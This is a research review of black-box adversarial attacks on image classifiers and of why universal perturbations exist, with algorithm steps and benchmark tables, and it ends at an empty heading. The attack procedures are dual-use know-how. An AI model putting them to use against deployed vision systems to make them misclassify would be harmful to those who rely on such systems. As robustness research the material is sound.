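*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) turns the search for a corner into choosing a set of pixel values. The attack raises the values in the set by $\varepsilon$ and lowers all others by $\varepsilon$. To choose the set, the attacker repeatedly adds whichever element raises the loss most until no addition helps, then removes elements whose removal raises the loss.

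Testing every element before every addition would take too many queries, so the attacker keeps a ranked list of the gains measured earlier and retests only the top candidate. If that candidate still ranks first, the attacker adds it without retesting the rest. This shortcut chooses the same element as a full retest if gains only shrink as the set grows. Moon and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a classifier's gains don't behave this way. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, greedy addition still usually reached losses comparable to those of a white-box attack.

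The search starts with large square blocks instead of single pixels. After each round, the attacker splits every block into four and continues from the signs already chosen. Most attacks succeed before the blocks become small.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) dropped the fixed grid and the ranked list. In the L-infinity version, the attacker starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by $\varepsilon$. The attacker then draws a square at a random position and picks a new sign for each colour's change, which applies to every pixel in the square. One query gives the margin loss of the new image, and the attacker keeps the square if that loss is the lowest so far.

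The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. At first, a square covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. The side length falls to about 35 pixels after 10 iterations, 18 after 200 and 3 by the end. This schedule allows rapid progress early and corrections later. Unlike SimBA, the attack can undo an earlier change by drawing another square over it.

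Squares suit convolutional networks, which begin by applying small square filters at every position in the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete filter windows. With 3 by 3 filters, for example, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows. Rectangles with the same 36 pixels contain fewer: 14 for a 4 by 9 rectangle and 10 for a 3 by 12 rectangle.

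Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour one sign within the square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the mean from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26.

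The median number of queries for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was one, so the random stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images that the network had classified correctly.

An L2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker cannot change each pixel value independently. The attacker picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in the other, which keeps the total at the limit.

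### When local slopes mislead

Some defended models have a loss that is almost flat near an ordinary image, or one that rises and falls over tiny distances, so the slope at the image poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can cause gradient-based attacks to fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget, which makes the model appear robust.

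Square Attack avoids the problem by comparing complete perturbations of the maximum allowed size. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST model trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. They attacked it using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 2.5 and measured how many images it still classified correctly.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Scores | 94.9% |
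| SimBA | Scores | 75.8% |
| PGD, one start | Weights and gradients | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | Weights and gradients | 36.0% |
| Bandits | Scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 2.4% |

SignHunter works out the signs of the gradient by flipping the signs of blocks of pixels, from coarse to fine. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, takes repeated gradient steps within the budget. PGD from one start would have made the model seem fairly robust, but Square Attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image.

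SimBA doesn't estimate a gradient either, but it did worse than PGD. Its small steps from the original image probably leave it exposed to the same misleading region, so the size of an attack's trial changes matters as well as whether it estimates a gradient.

### What the query counts show under equal limits

SimBA's original figures cannot be compared directly with Square Attack's, because Guo and colleagues limited the number of iterations but let the L2 norm vary, while Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the norm at 5 and allowed 10,000 queries. Under the latter limits, the cosine version of SimBA succeeded on 87.3% of images against ResNet-50, compared with 97.8% in its original test. Square Attack succeeded on 99.3% and Bandits on 93.2%.

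In that comparison, SimBA's mean of 582 queries was slightly lower than Square Attack's 616, but Square Attack's mean includes more of the difficult images. On images where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 563 queries and Square Attack 287.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares SimBA and Square Attack with its own method, RIBA, under the same limits as the earlier L-infinity experiments. For each image, the RIBA attacker trains two small models from scratch, an actor and a critic. The actor holds an average and a spread for each value of the perturbation and uses them to generate candidates. The critic is a tiny network that learns to predict a candidate's score margin.

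After every query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times on results already collected, which takes computing time but no more queries. The attacker uses the critic's gradients rather than the target's. As in ZOO, the margin compares logarithms of the scores. When Krone and colleagues removed the logarithm in a test on CIFAR-10, the mean number of queries rose from 107 to 579.

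The following results are for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Reported by | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
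| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| SimBA | Krone and colleagues | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Square Attack | Krone and colleagues | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| RIBA | Krone and colleagues | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |

The two tests used different samples of images, but their results for Square Attack agree closely. This makes the rest of the table easier to trust. The gap between RIBA and Square Attack is small. On the 5% of images hardest for each attack, RIBA needed a mean of 2,069 queries and Square Attack needed 2,779.

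Results also depend on the model's architecture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches instead of starting with many small filters. On this model, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack (79 queries against 102) but a higher mean (311 against 204). Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 was only 31, so its stripes seem less effective on transformers. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, both attacks succeeded on every image, and RIBA averaged 107 queries to Square Attack's 147.

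In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks, some score-based and some label-only, in a common code base on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Square Attack was the best score-based random search, and SignHunter was the best score-based gradient estimator. MCG was the best score-based attack overall, but it also uses a substitute model, so its lead doesn't show what an attacker can do with scores alone.

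Zheng and colleagues also found that some images are hard to attack with any method, partly because they lie far from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

### Superpixels, pixel-by-pixel search and global optimisers

Other recent work changes the shape of the region or how the attacker chooses the next trial. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attacker first raises every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, then flips the sign of this change for one colour channel in one superpixel at a time, keeping the flip unless the loss falls. After trying every superpixel, the attacker divides the image into smaller superpixels.

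Oe and colleagues tested the attack on 19 ImageNet models, most of them designed to be robust, using 5,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. After 1,000 iterations, its success rate was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method for each model. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack.

These rates measure error against the true label, so they include mistakes the model made before the attack. The differences between attacks on the same model are still meaningful, but the rates aren't comparable with those in the table above.

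*GreedyPixel* searches one pixel at a time. Each of a pixel's three colours can change by plus or minus $\varepsilon$, which gives eight combinations, and the attacker tries all eight and keeps the best. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, but one over a 224 by 224 image would take about 401,000. Wang and colleagues therefore use a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first, so their attack, like MCG, uses more than the target's scores.

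General-purpose optimisers have been less efficient. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, first repeated a greedy pixel search on the same images with different random seeds. The runs ended with different perturbations and losses, which is evidence that a local search can stop at many different solutions. They then tried seven global optimisers, including genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and combine or alter the better ones.

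Each optimiser had 500 candidates and up to 500 iterations, which allows about 250,000 queries per run. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, none succeeded with an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The best reached 90% success with a budget of 0.1, and several reached 100% with 0.2. Square Attack succeeded on every image with a budget of 0.05 and an average of 73 queries, though on a different network, ResNet-50.

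The optimiser study reports the time to a first success in queries, but it includes averages of exactly 1, which make sense only if the unit is a generation of 500 candidates. Without a penalty on the perturbation's size, nearly all successes came in the first generation, before the optimisers could improve much on random guesses. The ImageNet success rates come in steps of five percentage points, as they would if only 20 images were tested.

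### Searching inside an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in stages, often from a compressed representation called a latent. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, the attacker converts a photograph into a noisy latent, then removes the noise in five steps, changing the latent along the way. The target's scores guide these changes. The finished image can differ from the original in texture or detail as well as in small changes to pixels.

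The experiments covered eleven classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With at most 720 queries per image, the best basic version, which estimated a gradient in the latent space, reduced average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1%. Square Attack, adapted to the same space, reduced it to 24.1%, and SimBA to 70.8%. This reversed the usual ranking, in which random search outperforms gradient estimation. Square patches lose much of their advantage here because the target's filters operate on the decoded image, not the latent.

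The attack limits changes to the latent but not to the final pixels, so the accuracy of 12.1% cannot be compared with success rates under a pixel budget of 0.05. Chen, Cheng and colleagues assessed the images with FID, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set (lower is better). FID rose only from 57.8 for the clean images to 59.6 for the altered ones, but it describes the whole set and doesn't guarantee that each altered photograph still shows the same thing.

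### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to a model's training so that it learns to classify them correctly. It greatly reduces the success of attacks that stay within the budget used in training. In Oe and colleagues' test, Superpixel Attack left 30.6% of images misclassified by an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, compared with 87.3% by the ordinary ResNet-50. The 30.6% includes some images that the ConvNeXt-L misclassified even without an attack.

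Square Attack's lead over the parsimonious attack also disappeared on most of the robust models. On the ordinary ResNet-50 it led 84.6% to 72.0% after 1,000 iterations, but on the robust ConvNeXt-L it trailed slightly, 28.8% to 29.2%.

The low success rates are not mainly due to the lack of gradients. Krone and colleagues attacked one of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images. PGD, which had the model's gradients and 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18. With the same budget, RIBA succeeded every time on the undefended ResNet-18. With only 100 images, the true success rate on the robust model could plausibly be between about 11% and 27%.

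Results on MNIST also show that scores can be nearly as useful as gradients against robust models. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the best earlier attack had reduced one adversarially trained model's accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. On a second model, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the previous best of 93.33%. For these results, Andriushchenko and colleagues used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image, far more queries than the attack needs on an ordinary classifier.

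The diffusion attack was much more successful against the four adversarially trained models in its test, all from the Inception family, reducing their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6% with at most 720 queries per image. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for small pixel changes, and the diffusion attack isn't restricted to those.

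## Why does a perturbation made for one image fail on others, when some patterns work on most?

The score-based attacks described so far use the scores of one image at a time, so there is no reason to expect the resulting perturbation to work on other images.

This limitation comes from the attack's objective, so it doesn't prove that scores can't be used to find universal perturbations. Proving that would require showing either that no small perturbation fools the classifier on most images, or that such perturbations exist but an attacker can't find them from scores. White-box attacks can settle whether they exist, because a perturbation's effect doesn't depend on how the attacker found it. Whether scores are enough to find one is a separate question.

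### Two images with conflicting gradients

Suppose an image has three pixel values, and the attacker can change each by at most 1. The loss gradient is (4, 0, 2) for image A and (−4, 0, 2) for image B. If the loss is linear, these perturbations have the following effects.

| Perturbation | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | +6 | −2 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | +6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +2 | +2 |

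An attacker who sees only A's scores will aim for (1, 0, 1), which raises A's loss as far as the budget allows. The same perturbation lowers B's loss, because changing the first pixel value has opposite effects on the two images' losses. Changing only the third value raises both losses.

Whether (0, 0, 1) fools the classifier depends on how far the loss must rise before the label changes. If a rise of 1.5 is enough, the perturbation works on both images. If the loss must rise by 5, it fails on both, even though each image has a perturbation of its own that succeeds. To succeed with the shared direction, the attacker would have to raise the third value by 2.5, which is well over the budget. Two images can therefore share a direction that raises the loss on both, but not by enough to change either label within the budget.

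The average loss isn't enough to identify the perturbation that works on both images, because all three perturbations raise it by 2. If an image's loss must rise by 1.5 to fool the classifier, the first two perturbations each succeed on only one image, while the third succeeds on both.

Real images have so many pixel values that weak agreement between their gradients can add up. Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels of most images with only about 60% of the gradient signs correct, so a fixed pattern that matched that share of the signs for most images could plausibly do the same.

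### How far single-image perturbations carry over

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen image on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, then scaled it to different sizes and added it to held-out images. At an L2 norm of 2,000, their universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. The single-image perturbation fooled it much less often than the universal one, as did the sum of the single-image perturbations for a whole set of images. An attacker therefore can't make a universal perturbation simply by adding up single-image ones.

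A perturbation made for one image can fail even on that image if it is shifted. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made targeted perturbations for 256 images and a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes. When they shifted a perturbation by more than eight pixels relative to its image, its success rate fell to the chance level of 10%. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect after larger shifts. This shows how closely an ordinary perturbation depends on the part of the image it covers, though the experiment didn't test it on other images.

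In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason by comparing VGG-19's logits for an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none, to measure how closely the logits of the sum followed those of each part.

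Adding a single-image perturbation to its image changed the label, but the logits of the sum still resembled the image's logits more than the perturbation's. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the logits of the sum resembled the perturbation's more, and their correlation with the image's logits was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a single-image perturbation forms recognisable features only in combination with its own image, while a universal perturbation contains features of its own.

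Their main example uses one photograph, but they also tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs by adding the two in each pair together. For 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the photograph with the matching label also had the higher correlation.

### Building a universal perturbation with the model's weights

The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues works through a set of images and repeatedly corrects one perturbation $v$:

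1. Start with $v$ equal to zero.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and skip it if $v$ already changes its label.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra perturbation that moves $x_i+v$ across the decision boundary.
4. Add it to $v$, and bring $v$ back within the budget if it has become too large.
5. Keep going through the set until $v$ fools the model on the desired share of images.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, a white-box method that approximates the shortest route to the boundary.

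The example with images A and B shows why this can succeed where a perturbation for one image fails. Suppose each label changes when the loss has risen by 1.5. The smallest perturbation that changes A's label is $v$ = (0.30, 0, 0.15). This lowers B's loss by 0.9, so the correction for B has to raise it by 2.4, and $v$ becomes (−0.18, 0, 0.39). Correcting for A again gives (0.11, 0, 0.53), and then for B gives (−0.06, 0, 0.62). The corrections to the first value keep changing sign and shrinking, while those to the third add up. The perturbation approaches (0, 0, 0.75), which raises both losses by exactly 1.5.

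Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 held-out images. They again limited each perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000.

| Network | Held-out fooling rate, L-infinity | Held-out fooling rate, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
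| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Fooling rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher on the images used to build the perturbations than on held-out images, so the perturbations had barely overfitted. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of held-out images.

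A network also has many different universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and ran the algorithm again on GoogLeNet, they got patterns that looked similar but pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Shared directions at the decision boundary

The shortest path from an image to the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction, called the normal, shows which way the boundary faces near that image. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. On ImageNet, that noise must have an L2 norm of about 20,000, ten times the limit for universal perturbations.

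Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many held-out images, scaled each to length 1 and put them into a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the normals extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These values fell much faster for CaffeNet's normals than for random vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation of norm 2,000 built from the first 100 of these perpendicular directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of other images, compared with 10% for unrestricted noise.

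However, singular values stay the same when a normal's sign is flipped. For images A and B, the normals are (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0, 0.45). The larger singular value, 1.26, corresponds to the first pixel value, where the normals have opposite signs. The third pixel value, where the normals match, has a singular value of only 0.63. Quickly falling singular values therefore show that the normals lie along common lines, but not that the same step along a line fools the classifier on every image.

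Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) made this distinction part of their theory in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They first treated the boundary near each image as flat and looked for a universal direction, one that changes most labels if the attacker can choose to add or subtract it for each image. A two-class linear classifier has one such direction, but a fixed perturbation can fool it on only half the images if the classes are balanced.

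If the normals to the decision boundary lie close to a subspace of $m$ dimensions, a universal perturbation with a length proportional to $\sqrt m$ provably exists. Random noise needs a length proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a linear classifier, $m$ is at most one less than the number of classes. For deep networks, $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed length is too large to explain why small universal perturbations work.

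Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' alternative explanation is that the boundary curves around the image, which they call positive curvature. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 unit ahead of the image. If the boundary is flat, a sideways step never reaches it. If the boundary curves so that the class's region fits inside a circle of radius 5, a step of 3 units to either side is enough to reach the boundary.

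The second theorem assumes that most directions in some $m$-dimensional subspace have positive curvature of at least $\kappa$ near almost every image. A universal perturbation then exists with a norm of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

where the distance from each image to the boundary is 1 and $\delta$ is a share of images on which the perturbation may fail. (It may also fail on a further share, because some directions in the subspace don't curve enough.) Sharper curvature makes the guaranteed perturbation smaller. The proof also gives a recipe, because it shows that random vectors from the subspace are likely to be universal perturbations.

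Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 100 CIFAR-10 training images to find the directions with the largest average positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of held-out images, at a fifth of the norm that random noise would need to fool it on most images. Their 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a comparable rate. Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. The curved subspace also explains why one network has so many different universal perturbations.

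Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, also found that the curved directions are largely the same across images. But curvature alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape, although in neural networks attacks tend to succeed in the curved directions.

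In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundary curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. At every boundary point, a ResNet's boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature was more often negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image.

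This is compatible with the theorem, which needs positive curvature only in a small shared subspace. However, the average curvature also tended to be negative within the subspaces formed by the directions in which the boundary was closest. Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each image, so their result doesn't directly test the shared directions. It still rules out positive curvature as a general property of the boundary near images.

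They also found that adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it further from the images. Earlier, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) found that single-image perturbations shared a direction for an ordinary MNIST model but not for adversarially trained models. Both results suggest that universal perturbations should be harder to find for adversarially trained models.

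### Disturbing an early layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the decision boundary and attacked the network's intermediate results. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers for the next layer. For a small perturbation $\varepsilon$, the change at layer $i$ is approximately $J_i(x)\varepsilon$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ contains the slope of every number in the layer with respect to every pixel value. They looked for the perturbation that changes the layer most over a batch of images:

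$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty=10}\;\sum_j \lVert J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\rVert_q^q$$

They set $q$ to 10, which gives most weight to the largest changes. The solution is a generalised singular vector. Its sign is arbitrary because $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ change the layer by the same amount.

For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the combined Jacobian would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid building it by using automatic differentiation to multiply vectors by the matrix and its transpose, repeating these multiplications until the perturbation converges. Like the boundary methods, this method requires the model's weights.

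In tests on 50,000 images, the best perturbations built from 64 images had fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. A perturbation built from only 16 images still had a fooling rate of 56%. Layers near the input generally gave better results than later ones. The patterns resemble edges, so Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they interfere with the network's edge detection.

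The size of the change a perturbation causes at a layer is only a rough guide to how often it fools the network. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50%, while an earlier layer had a singular value of 1,166 and a fooling rate of 52%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) presents a later version of the method that also limits how many pixels the perturbation may change.

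### Why fooled images end up in the same few classes

An untargeted universal perturbation can send images to any wrong class, but it sends most of them to only a few. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the wrong class that received most of its images. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group pointed to one dominant label. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a perturbation is likely to push an image into one of those regions.

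Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. They built a perturbation that made the logits of each perturbed image as different as possible from those of the clean image, without choosing a target class. Its fooling rate was 97.4%, and the network classified 90.1% of all perturbed images as "brain coral".

The size of a class's region can't by itself explain the share of images that receive its label. If it did, "brain coral" would have to occupy more space than the other 999 classes together, and random noise should often produce that label. But when Zhang and colleagues added noise that changed 42.7% of the labels, only 0.1% of images became "brain coral". The dominant label also changed when they built the perturbation from images of a different class, which a fixed set of large regions can't explain.

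Their argument depends on a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which region size is the only cause. The region for "brain coral" might be large in the directions that universal perturbations use, even if random noise rarely reaches it.

Zhang and colleagues explain the dominant label through the perturbation's own logits. When they gave VGG-16 the perturbation alone, the classes with the highest logits were almost the same, and in almost the same order, as when they averaged the logits over perturbed images. The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the clean image in the first few layers, but closer to its response to the perturbation in most later layers. As they optimised the perturbation, both its dominance and the fooling rate increased.

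*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that targeted universal perturbations sharply reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in the network's layers. It attributes the drop to strong features in the perturbation that make the network settle on a class at an earlier layer.

Some images still keep their label, and different universal perturbations often fail on the same ones. In the VGG-16 experiments, one universal perturbation failed on 1,282 of 50,000 images and another on 1,307. If the failures were unrelated, about 34 images would be in both groups, but 1,028 were. The resistant images tended to contain many edges or repeated patterns. An attacker who averages over a random sample of images will therefore use some queries on images whose labels hardly any universal perturbation can change.

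### What the explanations predict

These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when the perturbation's sign is reversed and which labels the fooled images get. An attacker could observe both from outputs alone.

| Explanation | Reversed perturbation | Labels of fooled images |
|---|---|---|
| Normals in a shared subspace | Fools the model on a different group of images | The classes across each image's nearby boundary |
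| Shared positive curvature | Works about as well | No particular class |
| Disturbance of an early layer | Disturbs the layer about as much | Varied, with low confidence |
| Dominant features | Loses its effect, unless the reversed pattern also resembles a class | Mostly the class assigned to the perturbation alone |
| Large class regions | No clear prediction | The same few classes, even with strong random noise |

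The concentration on "brain coral" favours the dominant-features explanation, at least for perturbations made by modern optimisation. The singular-vector perturbations seem to work differently. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that these perturbations usually left the network with low confidence in its new label, and in one example the highest score fell to about the level of the second highest. This looks more like damage to the image's features than the addition of a strong feature of another class.

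A perturbation can also use more than one of these mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that Jetley and colleagues argue that universal perturbations use the highly curved directions to act like features. Curvature would then describe the boundary's shape along these directions, while the logits show what the network detects in them.

Park and colleagues tested how much information about a class these features carry. They gave each image a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and trained a new network on the perturbed images with the targets as labels. Because the targets were random, the perturbations were the only useful clue to the labels. On ordinary images from ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the network reached 74.5% after training with single-image perturbations but only 23.2% after training with universal ones.

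Accuracy fell quickly as Park and colleagues required each perturbation to work on more images, from 57.1% with perturbations built from two images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Most of the features that a single-image perturbation can use are apparently useless when one pattern has to work on many images, as in the example where A and B agreed on only one pixel value. Universal patterns look more like their target class to people. When magnified, they contain shapes such as birds and the heads of dogs, and the most recognisable patches had the highest success rates on their own.

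None of these accounts is generally accepted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, universal or not.

### Recent white-box results

White-box methods can now change the predictions of older convolutional networks on nearly all images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports fooling rates of 98.4% on VGG-16, 97.8% on VGG-19, 93.3% on GoogLeNet and 92.9% on ResNet-152. The 2016 experiments, which used the same L-infinity limit of 10 and the same number of images, reached between 77.8% and 84.0% on these networks.

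Their method makes the problem harder during the search so that the perturbation doesn't rely on details of one model or one set of images. For each batch of 125 images, they slightly adjust a copy of the network to classify the clean images more confidently. They then adjust the images to lower the loss further, and update the perturbation to raise the loss on this harder combination. The permitted adjustments grow over 20 passes through the data. A score-based attacker can't copy the whole procedure, because it changes the model's weights.

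The number of images needed has also fallen. The 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues used 64 images, with random crops, flips and small rotations to prevent overfitting, and reached 96.0% on VGG-16 and 91.8% on ResNet-50. With 32 images, the rates were 93.5% and 91.8%. Needing fewer images would help an attacker who has only scores, because each trial of a universal perturbation takes one query per image. However, such an attacker gets only one set of scores from each image in a trial, while a white-box attacker gets a full gradient.

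These high rates come from convolutional networks and may not hold for vision transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies that found universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks to be limited when used on transformers. *CaptionFool* (2026), which presents a universal attack on image-captioning models, describes vision transformers as more robust than convolutional networks but still vulnerable. It attributes the difference to transformers relating patches across the whole image instead of concentrating on local features.

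If transformers have such an advantage, it doesn't seem to come from a lack of nearby adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared networks trained on unlabelled images. In one strong setting, single-image PGD attacks reduced a transformer trained with MoCoV3 to 1.14% accuracy and a ResNet trained the same way to 1.06%. With DINO, another training method, the transformer kept 8.58% and the ResNet 0.18%. If universal perturbations are much weaker on transformers, the more likely reason is that images share fewer vulnerable directions, or that methods developed for convolutional networks search for the wrong ones.

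## Can a search over many images find a universal perturbation from scores alone?

White-box attacks have shown that universal perturbations exist for many classifiers. An attacker who has only scores can look for one by adding the same perturbation to a whole set of images and keeping it if the scores improve, on balance, for the attacker. Koga and Takemoto described such a search in their 2021 preprint and tested it on medical images. The journal version, *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Koga and Takemoto, 2022), reports the same fooling rates and adds details about the settings and the resources the search needs.

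### SimBA on a whole set of images

In SimBA, the attacker changes one image in a random direction and keeps the change if the score of the image's class falls. In Koga and Takemoto's version, the attacker looks at the total score over a set of images $X$:

1. Query every image $x$ in the set and record its label $C(x)$. Start with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero.
2. Draw a direction $q$ at random and form the trial perturbation $\delta'=\delta-\eta q$. If $\delta'$ exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
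3. Add $\delta'$ to every image, query them all and add up the scores of the original labels. Keep $\delta'$ if the total has fallen.
4. Otherwise, try $\delta+\eta q$ in the same way.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every label has changed or the number of iterations reaches 5,000.

The test in step 3 is

$$\sum_{x\in X}p_{C(x)}(x+\delta')<\sum_{x\in X}p_{C(x)}(x+\delta)$$

where $p_k$ is the score for class $k$. Suppose three images have scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for their original labels, a total of 2.30. A trial perturbation changes the scores to 0.95, 0.55 and 0.52, a total of 2.02. The attacker keeps it, although the model is now more confident about the first image.

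For a targeted attack, the attacker adds up the target class's scores instead and keeps a change if the total rises.

SimBA uses each direction only once, which limits the length of the perturbation. Here the attacker can draw the same direction again, so the correction in step 2 has to keep the perturbation within the budget. The directions are the smooth cosine patterns from SimBA, restricted to the lowest 28/299 of the frequencies. If that fraction applies to both rows and columns, it leaves 784 of the 89,401 patterns for each colour channel.

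For a small step, the change in the total loss depends on the sum of the images' gradients, so opposing effects on different images cancel out. In the earlier example of images A and B, an attacker who tests one pixel value at a time on their total loss discards any change to the first value, because its effects cancel, and keeps an increase in the third. This leads to the shared direction (0, 0, 1), even though other perturbations have the same average loss.

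Adding up plain scores also gives very confident images too little weight. With two classes, the slope of a score $p$ with respect to the gap between the logits is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999, so an uncertain image affects the total about 250 times as much as a very confident one. The images that are hardest to fool therefore have almost no influence on which early changes the attacker keeps.

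### Three medical tasks

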